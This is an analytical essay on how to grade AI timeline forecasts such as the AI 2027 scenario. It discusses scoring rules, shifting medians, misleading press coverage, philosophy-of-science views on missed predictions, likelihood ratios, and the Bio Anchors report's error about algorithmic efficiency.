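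|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | On time | 1 year off | 3 years off | 6 years off |
| 2030 | 3 years off | 2 years off | On time | 3 years off |
| 2033 | 6 years off | 5 years off | 3 years off | On time |

If the coder arrives in 2027, the story will be right and Lifland, who helped write it, will be off by three years. The team can take credit for the story or for Lifland's caution, but not both, and the same is true if the coder arrives in 2030.

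### Before the event has happened

Suppose someone had graded A and B at the end of 2028, a year before the event, when only three of the cutoffs had passed. A would have scored 0.50 and B 0.02, making B seem about 30 times as accurate. A year later A was ahead, although neither had changed any probabilities.

Until an event happens, the forecaster who gave it the lower probability always has the better score, and one who gave it no chance has a perfect score. A tracker that counts predictions with deadlines has the opposite bias, because the successes come in before the failures.

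The score at the end of 2028 contains some information, but the three cutoffs were hardly separate tests, because an event that hasn't happened by the end of 2028 can't have happened by 2026 or 2027 either. A gave a 45% chance that the event wouldn't happen by the end of 2028, and B gave 88%. It didn't happen, so B gave the actual outcome about twice the probability that A did. That is a modest lead, far less than 30 to 1.

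Instead of naming a leader, a grader can publish the final scores that are still possible.

| What happens next | A's total to 2029 | B's total to 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| The event comes in 2029 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| It comes later or never | 0.93 | 0.06 |

This table shows that B could still win easily or A could still win narrowly. The result also depends partly on where the grader stops. A places 35% of its probability after 2029 and B places 80% there, and the grader can't test either portion unless the cutoffs continue past 2029.

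The superhuman coder forecasts of April 2025 are still at this early stage. In August 2026 the forecasters still placed full automation of coding in the future, and none of the three probability distributions gives a superhuman coder much more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2026. If it hasn't arrived by the end of that year, each forecaster's penalty at that cutoff will be around 0.01, and the differences among them won't be meaningful. Scores at the end of 2028 will be more informative. Jurkovic gave the coder about a 50% chance of arriving by then, so if it hasn't, his penalty will be about 0.25 and FutureSearch's will be considerably smaller.

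### Medians move by themselves

A forecaster's median can become later without any change of mind. A's original median falls about two-thirds of the way through 2028. If 2026 passes without the event, A has to remove the 20% that was on that year and share out the rest in proportion. The chance of the event by the end of 2028 is then

(55 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 44%,

and by the end of 2029 it is 56%. The new median is the middle of 2029, about ten months later. A journalist could report that A had delayed the forecast, when all A had done was to cross a year off the calendar.

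This explains little of the change in Kokotajlo's dates, because only nine months passed between April 2025 and January 2026. He had changed his mind by November 2025, when he wrote that events seemed to be moving somewhat slower than the scenario and that his answer was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

When a forecaster revises their probabilities often, the grader has to decide which version to score. For *AI 2027*, the natural choice is the set published with the story, since those were the probabilities its readers could have consulted. A grader who wants to judge the forecaster rather than the document can score every version, weighted by how long it stood, roughly as Metaculus does with its users. A forecaster who corrects a mistake quickly then scores better than one who waits, but the original mistake still counts.

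### The headlines of January 2026

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model had. Several newspapers and magazines then reported that the forecasters had changed their date. *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), an article in the business magazine Inc., opens with the claim that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. It then reports that he now expected superintelligence in 2034.

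*AI 2027* has no such prediction for April 2027, and even its race ending places the deaths in 2030.

The AI Futures Project published a list of corrections, complaining that articles in the Guardian, Inc. and the Daily Mirror had implied that the team was confident about 2027. It said that others, including the Independent and the Washington Post, had compared the team's old mode with a newer median or with a number from the new model. Some had treated the date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, although the site's default result used Lifland's estimates.

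That website figure was a third kind of number. The project set every parameter in the model to its median and ran the model once. The result can differ quite a lot from the median of many runs with varying parameters, for the same reason that a story made of typical steps may not take a typical amount of time.

Comparing equivalent figures gives a smaller change. The project treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year, and the table does the same for the medians.

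| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story's year and Inc.'s new date | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3½ years |

The journalists were right that the dates had moved later. FutureSearch, which had the latest dates of all in April 2025, also noted with some satisfaction that the others had moved towards its own. But the headline comparison at least doubled the size of the change. (A grader can't simply extend the table to the present, because the forecasts in the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* are conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible.)

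The project admitted that the comparison was "tricky", because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Its critics similarly argue that people take a date from a title and a vivid story, regardless of any footnote. The year is in the scenario's name and web address, and the chapters are dated to the month. The medians were in a supplement and, by Kokotajlo's account, in the scenario's first footnote, where they were described as somewhat later than the events depicted. Some critics also worry that if nothing dramatic has happened by 2028, the public may conclude that the people who warn about AI are always wrong, and may ignore the next warning.

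In April 2025, readers understood the scenario in different ways. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Even God Can't Skip the Bureaucrats* (2025) introduced it as a report on what five experts "predict will happen" by the end of 2027, even though its author had read the whole thing. Max Harms wrote in *Thoughts on AI 2027* that nobody associated with the scenario, except perhaps Jurkovic, seemed to expect events to go as fast as it depicted. A commenter whose own median for AGI was the second half of 2028 agreed. Careful readers could find the authors' real views, but not just by reading the story carefully.

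The paragraph added to the foreword doesn't help the authors' case much. It is clear and in the right place, but it appeared more than seven months after publication, too late for most early readers. It also didn't prevent the January articles, which came out about two months later.

The authors are right that comparing a mode with a median doesn't measure a change of mind, but the critics have the better argument about what the scenario told the public. The team knew before publication that its leader's median had moved to 2028, and it could easily have printed two or three medians in a line under the title. If 2027 ends without the events the story describes, graders can fairly write that the story was too fast, but not that its authors had been sure of the date.

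Graders should treat sceptics the same way. Suppose someone publishes a book called *No AGI Before 2050*, with a note at the back that gives AGI a 25% chance by 2035, and AGI arrives in 2034. The title was wrong, and the note doesn't change that. But graders should use the 25% to assess the author's judgement, and it is a much better forecast than the 0% that most readers would have taken from the cover.

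### What to do with the two grades

Graders should score both the story and the stated probabilities, and report the two grades separately rather than average them, because they can differ widely. The story grade covers the account that readers received, including the order of events and their causes, which no table of medians contains. Anyone who plans to use the scenario as a plan needs this grade first. Grading the probabilities measures the forecasters' judgement, which helps people decide how much to trust the forecasters' next number.

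Graders often can't score the authors' stated probabilities, because most sentences in a scenario have none. Sometimes the authors published a probability for something close. For example, a grader could score a line about fully automated coding using the published spread for the superhuman coder, if the grader explains the substitution. Sometimes the authors gave only a rough range, as when they called it "plausible" that the climb through 2027 could go five times faster or slower. A grader could treat that as an 80% range, but "plausible" might equally have meant 50% or 95%, so the percentage would be the grader's choice.

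Graders can also show the score at several levels of confidence. A failed prediction gets a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.25 if the author gave it 50%, 0.64 at 80% and 0.90 at 95%. Readers can then choose the level that seems fair to them, and the ranking of two forecasters will often be the same at every level.

Authors could make all this unnecessary by attaching a probability to each line, though few readers would enjoy reading a story written that way. Publishing only the number of details they expect to come true would be almost as useful. Suppose a team lists 40 details in its story and predicts that about 14 will come true. If 15 do, the story was wrong on 25 of the 40, but the team estimated its reliability accurately. If each detail had an independent 35% chance of coming true, the count would typically differ from 14 by about √(40 × 0.35 × 0.65), or 3. Details in a story tend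 to succeed or fail together, so a somewhat larger difference wouldn't be alarming.

A probability is worth very little if the authors supply it after the event. Suppose a sceptic writes that AI will not replace programmers by 2028, and it does. The sceptic may sincerely remember giving it a 30% chance, because hindsight affects memories of probabilities as much as it affects readings of a text. Unless the sceptic wrote down the 30% before the event, the grader should mark the prediction wrong and leave the Brier score blank.

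## When does a missed prediction count against the whole scenario?

*AI 2027* predicted that the best coding agent of mid-2025 would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best score was 74.5%. A critic could conclude that the scenario's whole account of AI progress is wrong. A defender could reply that the account is sound and that something smaller failed, such as the date or the test. The miss can't settle the argument, because the prediction relied on several assumptions.

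The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem in the early twentieth century, writing that a physicist "can never subject an isolated hypothesis to experimental test". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives his example. Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but an experiment by Foucault showed the opposite. Duhem argued that this result counted against the theory and its supporting assumptions as a group, without showing which of them was wrong. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all knowledge in the middle of the century. Someone who expects brick houses on Elm Street and sees none can change their mind about the houses, about what brick looks like, or about which street they are on.

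The psychologist Paul Meehl wrote the whole group of assumptions as a formula in 1990. A summary of his article, *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), gives it as

(*T* + *A*ₜ + *A*ᵢ + *C*ₚ + *C*ₙ) → (if *O*₁, then *O*₂).

If the observation on the right fails, at least one item on the left is false. The table lists the items for the SWE-bench prediction.

| Symbol | Meaning | In this prediction |
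|---|---|---|
| *T* | The theory | AI is improving fast enough to automate coding in 2027 |
| *A*ₜ | Supporting theories | Better coding agents get higher scores on this type of problem |
| *A*ᵢ | Instruments | The benchmark accepts correct solutions |
| *C*ₚ | Other things being equal | No company shifts its effort away from coding |
| *C*ₙ | Test conditions | Everyone allows the same number of attempts |

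Flaws in the benchmark may explain part of this miss. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held scores near 80%, because other analyses had put the error rate at 5–10% and various models had between them solved 87% of the problems. But in February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so an agent that solved every problem correctly might have scored only about 84%, slightly below the scenario's target. (Models had also seen some of the problems in training, which may be how some of them later scored higher.) But the best score in mid-2025 was almost ten points below 84%, so faulty tests can't explain the whole miss.

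### Neptune, Vulcan and the right to repair

When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Adams and Leverrier calculated where that planet should be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit didn't match the theory either, astronomers tried the same repair and proposed a planet called Vulcan between Mercury and the Sun. Vulcan doesn't exist, and Mercury's orbit had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general relativity. Both repairs looked reasonable beforehand, so a rule that always allowed such repairs, or one that always forbade them, would have been wrong in one of the two cases.

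Karl Popper asked whether a theory could be refuted. In a passage quoted in Error Statistics' *Heads I win, tails you lose*, he admired the 1919 test of Einstein's theory because the theory would have been refuted by the results that everyone before Einstein would have expected. He contrasted this with psychological theories whose supporters could explain any human behaviour.

Stretching the scenario's calendar has a mixed record by this standard. The February 2026 version, which put takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030, was risky because an automated coder in 2027 would contradict it. Six months later, the authors estimated a faster pace, which allowed for an automated coder in mid-2027. If they can re-estimate the pace every six months, hardly any course of events will refute the scenario. A grader can restore the risk of refutation by holding each version to its own dates and checking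 whether a single pace fits all the predictions. In February a single pace didn't fit well, because the individual paces ranged from 0.17 for uplift to slightly above 1 for revenue.

Imre Lakatos thought scientists were often right to keep a theory after a failure. He distinguished a theory's hard core, which its supporters refuse to give up, from a protective belt of assumptions that they may adjust. A good adjustment predicts something new, grows out of the theory's own ideas and passes the new test. Proposing the planet Neptune met all three conditions, but proposing Vulcan failed the last one. Lakatos called a line of research degenerating if its supporters keep making adjustments that don't meet these conditions. Rubin (2025) points out a drawback in *Popper, Lakatos, & the Replication Crisis*, which is that anyone who takes this approach must accept that theories about causes can't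 be logically refuted. Defenders can always make another adjustment, and a critic can only show that the adjustments no longer meet Lakatos's conditions.

The *AI 2027* team lowered its estimate of how useful AI tools had been in early 2025 but kept roughly the same rate of improvement. This revision makes a new prediction, that the speed-up from AI will grow at the planned rate but stay below the level in the original scenario. So far that looks wrong, because the rough November 2026 estimate for Anthropic put the speed-up above that level. If the estimate's central figure is right, the original scenario predicted the speed-up better than the revision did.

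Meehl added that a theory deserves a defence after a missed prediction only if it has a good track record. *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* explains that he used this rule to combine Popper's demand for hard tests with Lakatos's idea of progress. A theory builds up its record, which Meehl called "money in the bank", by correctly predicting things that would be a "damn strange coincidence" if it were wrong. A near miss can also count in the theory's favour if the prediction was precise. Meehl judged precision by comparing the error with the whole range of values that seemed possible beforehand.

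The corrected time-horizon graph is a good test case for this rule, because the correction raised the pace on that item from 0.66 to 1.04 and readers had to decide whether to accept it. By then the scenario had earned a little credit from its other predictions. On the corrected version of OSWorld, scores could have ended up anywhere from Operator's 31% to 100%, and in late September the best model was three points short of the prediction, an error of 4% of that range. On SWE-bench Verified, the error was 10.5 of the 28 points between the starting score and 100%, or 38%, which is too large to earn any credit.

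The scenario did best on revenue. The authors predicted that OpenAI would reach an annualised $18 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached about $20 billion. The median respondent in the 2025 forecasting survey expected only $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined, and those companies reached $30.4 billion. Fresher data explains some of the authors' advantage, but they still came close on revenue when other people interested in AI had badly underestimated it. A record like this is enough to justify a correction that outsiders can check by running the old model, but not one that readers have to take on trust.

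### The excuses experts make

Philip Tetlock studied how experts on world politics react when their forecasts fail. In *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, he describes collecting conditional forecasts in advance, then following the experts' reactions as events seemed to confirm or contradict them. In the fuller account in *Expert Political Judgment*, experts also stated beforehand how likely an outcome was if their own view was right, and how likely it was if the main rival view was right. Those two numbers determine how much an expert's confidence in their view should change after the outcome is known. Experts who had been wrong generally changed their confidence less than they should have by their own numbers, and they offered reasons for doing so.

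*Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses* (Tetlock, 1998) found that experts were selective in using the argument that history had nearly gone another way. In one study they rejected it when it threatened their theory, and in a second they welcomed it when it excused their own failed forecasts. Both habits were stronger in people with a high need for closure and simplicity. Experts who defended themselves most strongly barely lowered their confidence, while those who offered weaker defences did lower it.

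Some excuses for a missed prediction are valid. A forecaster can fairly claim that only the timing was wrong if the earlier stages are appearing in the predicted order and the forecaster commits to a new date. Someone who said this in autumn 2025 about the 85% score turned out to be right, since agents reached it 10–12 months late. The excuse is much weaker for a political decision with no visible earlier stages.

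A forecaster may also defend a missed forecast by saying that its condition didn't hold. The condition has to be in the original text, so one that the scenario's authors added in August 2026 can't excuse a forecast from April 2025. Events must also have differed from the condition by enough to account for the miss.

A forecaster who claims that a predicted event almost happened needs a record made by someone else. An expert who had predicted the break-up of Canada could point to Quebec's 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by about one percentage point. AI companies rarely publish anything comparable. If a forecaster says that a company's leaders nearly agreed to a pause, a grader should ask to see minutes or messages from the time, and should ask whether the forecaster has ever admitted that a correct prediction almost failed.

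An outside shock excuses a miss only if it came from outside the forecast's subject. A pandemic might qualify, but a war over Taiwan wouldn't excuse a miss in a scenario about rivalry between the United States and China. The same rule applies to sceptics. Someone who predicted that language models would stop improving can't call a new training method an outside shock, because new methods are a large part of what an AI forecast is about.

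A collapse of investment is a harder case. In an Astral Codex Ten discussion, Scott Alexander guessed that it would slow AI by perhaps a year or two, because Google or another rich company would hire the failed companies' researchers and buy their data centres cheaply. If all the rich American backers gave up too, he expected the work to continue in China, two or three years slower. A commenter questioned these estimates because nobody would be paying for new chip factories. Alexander's guess is useful to a grader because he made it before any collapse. If one comes and powerful AI is five years late, then by his estimate the collapse explains at most three of those years.

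Missed predictions count against the whole scenario when each one needs a different excuse, even if each excuse is plausible. Suppose four misses each have a separate excuse with a 30% chance of being true. If the excuses are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. A single cause that explains all four misses, such as a general delay, is much easier to believe.

### What a miss does to the odds

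Tetlock's pair of numbers can show how much a single miss should matter. In an invented example, one view gives a milestone a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and a rival view gives it 5%. The likelihood ratio is the probability of what happened on the first view divided by its probability on the second:

if the milestone doesn't arrive: 0.60 / 0.95 = 0.63

if it arrives: 0.40 / 0.05 = 8.

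A reader multiplies their previous odds by this ratio. Someone who began at even odds should give the first view a probability of about 39% after a miss and 89% after a success. A miss lowers that probability only a little because it was likely under both views, while a success raises it a lot because success was at all likely only under the first.

The effect of several milestones depends on how they combine. The next table assumes independent milestones with the same probabilities.

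| What happened | Likelihood ratio | Chance of the first view, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| One miss | 0.63 | 39% |
| Five misses | 0.10 | 9% |
| Four misses and one success | 1.27 | 56% |

One success outweighs four misses here, so counting the first view as wrong four times out of five would be misleading. Five misses are serious only if they are separate pieces of evidence. If all five milestones needed an automated coder and none existed, the last four misses add almost no evidence to the first.

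In this calculation, the odds before the miss are Meehl's "money in the bank". If earlier successes had brought the first view to four to one, a single miss would leave it at about 2.5 to 1, or 72%. However, a view adjusted to fit the miss has to start with no such credit. It gives the miss a high probability by construction, so it deserves no credit for explaining it.

The ratio compares only the two views in the calculation. Both might be poor, and a third view that nobody wrote down might have predicted events better than either.

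### Do early predictions separate the rival views?

If two views give an event the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the outcome doesn't help show which view is right. In the comments on *Checking in on AI-2027*, Cole Wyeth suspected that this was true of most of the scenario's predictions for 2025. Wyeth wrote that even a "hardcore skeptic" would have been unlikely to make a much larger error than the scenario did.

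Steve Newman claimed more broadly on his blog, Second Thoughts, that an "explosive" view of AI, like the scenario's, and an "it's-complicated" view, in which real-world obstacles slow everything down, "do not diverge in their predictions" until strong AGI arrives. Lifland replied that, taken literally, this meant nobody could get any evidence about which view was right before then, although much of Newman's own article tried to interpret such evidence. Lifland expected plenty of evidence but nothing obviously conclusive, so he worried that people would fail to change their minds. Newman agreed that he had overstated the point and changed the sentence to say that the views do not diverge "much", though he added that even this might be inadequate.

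The size of the gap between the two views' probabilities matters a great deal. Suppose the explosive view is right and gives each of a series of independent predictions a 60% chance, while the rival view gives each 50%. It would take about 114 predictions, on average, for the evidence to favour the right view by ten to one. If the probabilities were 40% and 5%, it would take about four. A scorecard with 50 predictions on which the two views nearly agree can therefore contain less information about which is right than a handful on which they disagree sharply.

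Meehl saw a similar problem in psychology, where everything is correlated with everything else to some extent. He called this the crud factor. When he and David Lykken tested every pair of variables in a large dataset, 92% of the pairs had a statistically significant relationship, including boys' favourite workshop courses at school and the Lutheran synod they belonged to. A theory that predicts only that two things are related will therefore usually pass, whether or not it is true. Nearly every view of AI likewise predicts higher benchmark scores and more revenue, so a grader learns something only from the size of the increases.

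The AI Digest survey collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, mostly readers of AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. According to Epoch AI, half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that the result would be extremely bad.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
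|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning tasks (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

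(Some starting values include OpenAI's o3 model, whose results the survey added after some people had already answered.)

The respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk levels. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy, and OpenAI raised all three. The medians' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. A fourth question, about persuasion, was void because OpenAI dropped the category.

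People who expected human-level machines after 2030 made slightly more accurate predictions than people who expected them by 2030, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason the two groups did about equally well is that a long timeline doesn't always imply slow progress on benchmarks. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that powerful AI is decades away, and Epoch AI attributes a crucial part of his disagreement with Lifland to how much we can learn from benchmarks about progress towards it. If two people expect the same score but disagree about what it means, we can't tell from the score which of them is right.

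The survey can't test the more interesting disagreement because it included few real sceptics. Even in its slower group, most people expected human-level machines within about 15 years.

Revenue might separate the views better, since obstacles to using AI should reduce it. The survey's respondents expected faster progress than almost anyone, and they still underestimated revenue by nearly half. Kokotajlo and Lifland cited revenue growth as evidence against Newman's account of the difficulties businesses have with AI. Newman replied that about $60 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic was extraordinarily high for such a young technology, but extraordinarily low if the models were as capable as their benchmark scores implied. Both sides could explain the same figure because neither had written down what the other view predicted. Before the next results, each side could name a revenue figure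 that would surprise them.

One sceptic has published claims that do distinguish between the views. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt (2025) listed what AI would and wouldn't do by the end of 2027, partly because claiming afterwards to have been right wouldn't count without a public record.

| By the end of 2027 | Lunt | *AI 2027* | Does it separate the views? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | No | Yes | Yes |
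| Most people accept that language models are plateauing | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI stays on task much longer without supervision | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chinese spies steal a model's weights | No | Yes | Only the two texts |

In the last row, a theft would make Lunt's prediction wrong and the scenario's right, but it would have no bearing on Lunt's reason for expecting slow progress, which is that language models are good at "shallow" thinking (recall and step-by-step logic) and bad at the "deep" thinking behind jokes and discoveries. That theory is also hard to test. Lunt already counts much success at mathematics competitions as shallow thinking, and when a model does something else impressive, a defender can call that shallow too. Lunt partly addresses this problem by naming things that AI won't do, such as making important scientific breakthroughs, but then adds "except by accident". A grader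 should ask in advance how anyone would recognise an accidental breakthrough.

### Which claims carry the story

A missed prediction counts against the whole scenario when the scenario's conclusion depends on it. A practical test is to remove the prediction, however vivid, and see whether the conclusion changes. The rest of *AI 2027* stands if nobody uses AI agents to order burritos, but the story stops in early 2027 if AIs never speed up AI research.

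Whether a missed prediction counts against the scenario depends on which of its conclusions the grader is assessing. In the scenario, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind. In its grading of 2025, the AI Futures Project put the real gap between the leading American companies at zero to two months. The smaller gap hardly affects the date of an automated coder, since a close race doesn't slow anybody down. But it matters a great deal for the slowdown ending, in which the company uses a lead of a few months to make its AIs safer. A company with no lead would risk losing first place if it slowed down, so the miss counts more against that ending than against the timeline.

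A prediction can also come true for a different reason than the scenario gave. The scenario relies on much larger training runs. The authors estimated that no leading company had done a run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, though they were very unsure because companies keep such figures secret. If capabilities kept up with the scenario while the largest runs stopped growing, something other than scale alone was driving progress, and a forecast based on scale could go wrong later.

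Newman thinks the most important part of the scenario is how much AI speeds up its own development. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog agreed that this matters greatly for the takeoff, but noted that there is little good data on it. The claims that matter most can be the hardest to measure, and a total that weights every prediction equally will mostly reflect the ones that are easy to measure.

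### A forecast undone by one number

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a long report, known as Biological Anchors, on when AI might match people. She used five comparisons with biology, or anchors, to estimate how much computation it would take to train such an AI, then calculated when companies would be able to afford it. Her headline date was in the 2050s. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* examined why that date now seemed about 20 years too late when the report had been right about so much.

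Alexander's answer relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, which compared the assumptions in Cotra's model and Tom Davidson's later version with real data. The assumptions were close on spending and chip prices, but they included a gain in training efficiency from better algorithms of about 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%. Effective computation, which combines more computing power with better use of it, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the assumed 3.6-fold. With the new figures, the forecast from Davidson's model moved from 2043 to 2030.

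A simplified calculation shows how much each error mattered. It assumes constant growth and a gap of 12 orders of magnitude, roughly what Alexander describes. The real model was more complicated and gave later dates.

| Yearly growth | Computing power | Algorithms | Combined | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 2.8x | 1.3x | 3.6x | 22 |
| Only computing power corrected | 3.6x | 1.3x | 4.7x | 18 |
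| Only algorithms corrected | 2.8x | 3.0x | 8.4x | 13 |
| Both corrected | 3.6x | 3.0x | 10.7x | 12 |

Correcting the estimate for algorithms alone removes nine of the 22 years. An anchor that is wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by less than two years, even at the slower growth rate. Yet critics had concentrated on the anchors, because some of them were strange and the estimate for algorithms looked dull. One anchor was based on all the computation done by animal brains throughout evolution, most of it in nematode worms. Alexander found that the highest and lowest anchors cancelled out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changed the result. Cotra had written that she spent less time on the estimate for algorithms than on any other main part of the model, and based it mainly on one study of image recognition. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed this weakness, but mentioned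 it almost as an aside.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* blames the method rather than a single number. It compares the method to a government economist's forecast that allows for both the Second Coming and the arrival of generous aliens. The finance minister defends the forecast because the two cancel out, but a prime minister would reasonably distrust the rest of the economist's work. The post also argues that much recent progress came from letting models compute for longer before answering, which Cotra's model didn't measure. A commenter replied that longer computation had provided about two years of nearly free progress but soon becomes expensive, so it doesn't change the long-run picture much.

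In the discussion at Astral Codex Ten, another reader suggested that social pressure had largely determined Cotra's answer. The reader thought that if she had used the right figure for algorithms, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. Alexander doubted this because only one suitable study existed at the time, which left her little freedom. The reader replied that she must have had some freedom, since her own later update shortened her timeline through about five other changes. This is Duhem's problem again, six years later and with much better data. Early drafts would help settle the question by showing whether she chose her inputs before or after seeing the date they produced.

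Cotra's date hasn't failed yet, because the 2050s haven't arrived. Her critics are comparing an old forecast with newer ones. But her assumption about algorithms has already failed, so her date should lose most of its credibility. Her broader claim that more computation would produce steady, measurable progress remains mostly credible. The report also gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had warned that this range was too narrow because the model used fixed numbers for uncertain inputs.

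### Deciding in advance what would change the verdict

Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, complained that theories in the softer parts of psychology are usually neither refuted nor confirmed, but "merely fade away as people lose interest". A scenario could easily fade the same way if its defenders keep repairing it and its critics lose interest. Graders can prevent this by writing down in advance what evidence would change their minds.

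The reader who graded Aschenbrenner's essays stated what would change each verdict. His prediction that open-source models would fade was graded "Wrong", but the grade will go back to "Open" if their lag grows beyond about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. Requiring two generations prevents one unusually good proprietary model from reversing the grade. The threshold is demanding, because the lag was three to six months at the time of grading and would have to at least triple before the grade changed even to undecided. But Aschenbrenner's defenders can object to the threshold now, before they know who benefits from it.

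The *AI 2027* team has warned that at the end of 2026 it will probably still be hard to be highly confident about whether takeoff will begin in 2027. They plan to watch measures such as uplift, which the story puts at 1.9x by then. Suppose uplift has a 60% chance of reaching that level if a fast view is right and a 30% chance if a slow view is right. A reader who starts at even odds should then put 67% on the fast view if uplift reaches 1.9x and 36% if it doesn't. Either result should change people's plans a little, but neither would be enough to vindicate or refute the scenario.

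A grader can repeat this calculation for several dates. In this invented example, the two views give different chances that an automated coder will exist by each of three dates. The last column shows what a reader who began at even odds between them should think if there is still no automated coder by that date.

| By the end of | Fast view | Slow view | Chance of the fast view if there is no coder |
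|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 2% | 42% |
| 2029 | 60% | 5% | 30% |
| 2032 | 85% | 12% | 15% |

Each row replaces the one above it. Suppose the reader has decided to stop planning around the fast view when its chance falls below 20%. On these numbers, that will happen between 2029 and 2032 if no coder appears, so the end of 2027 is too early to stop.
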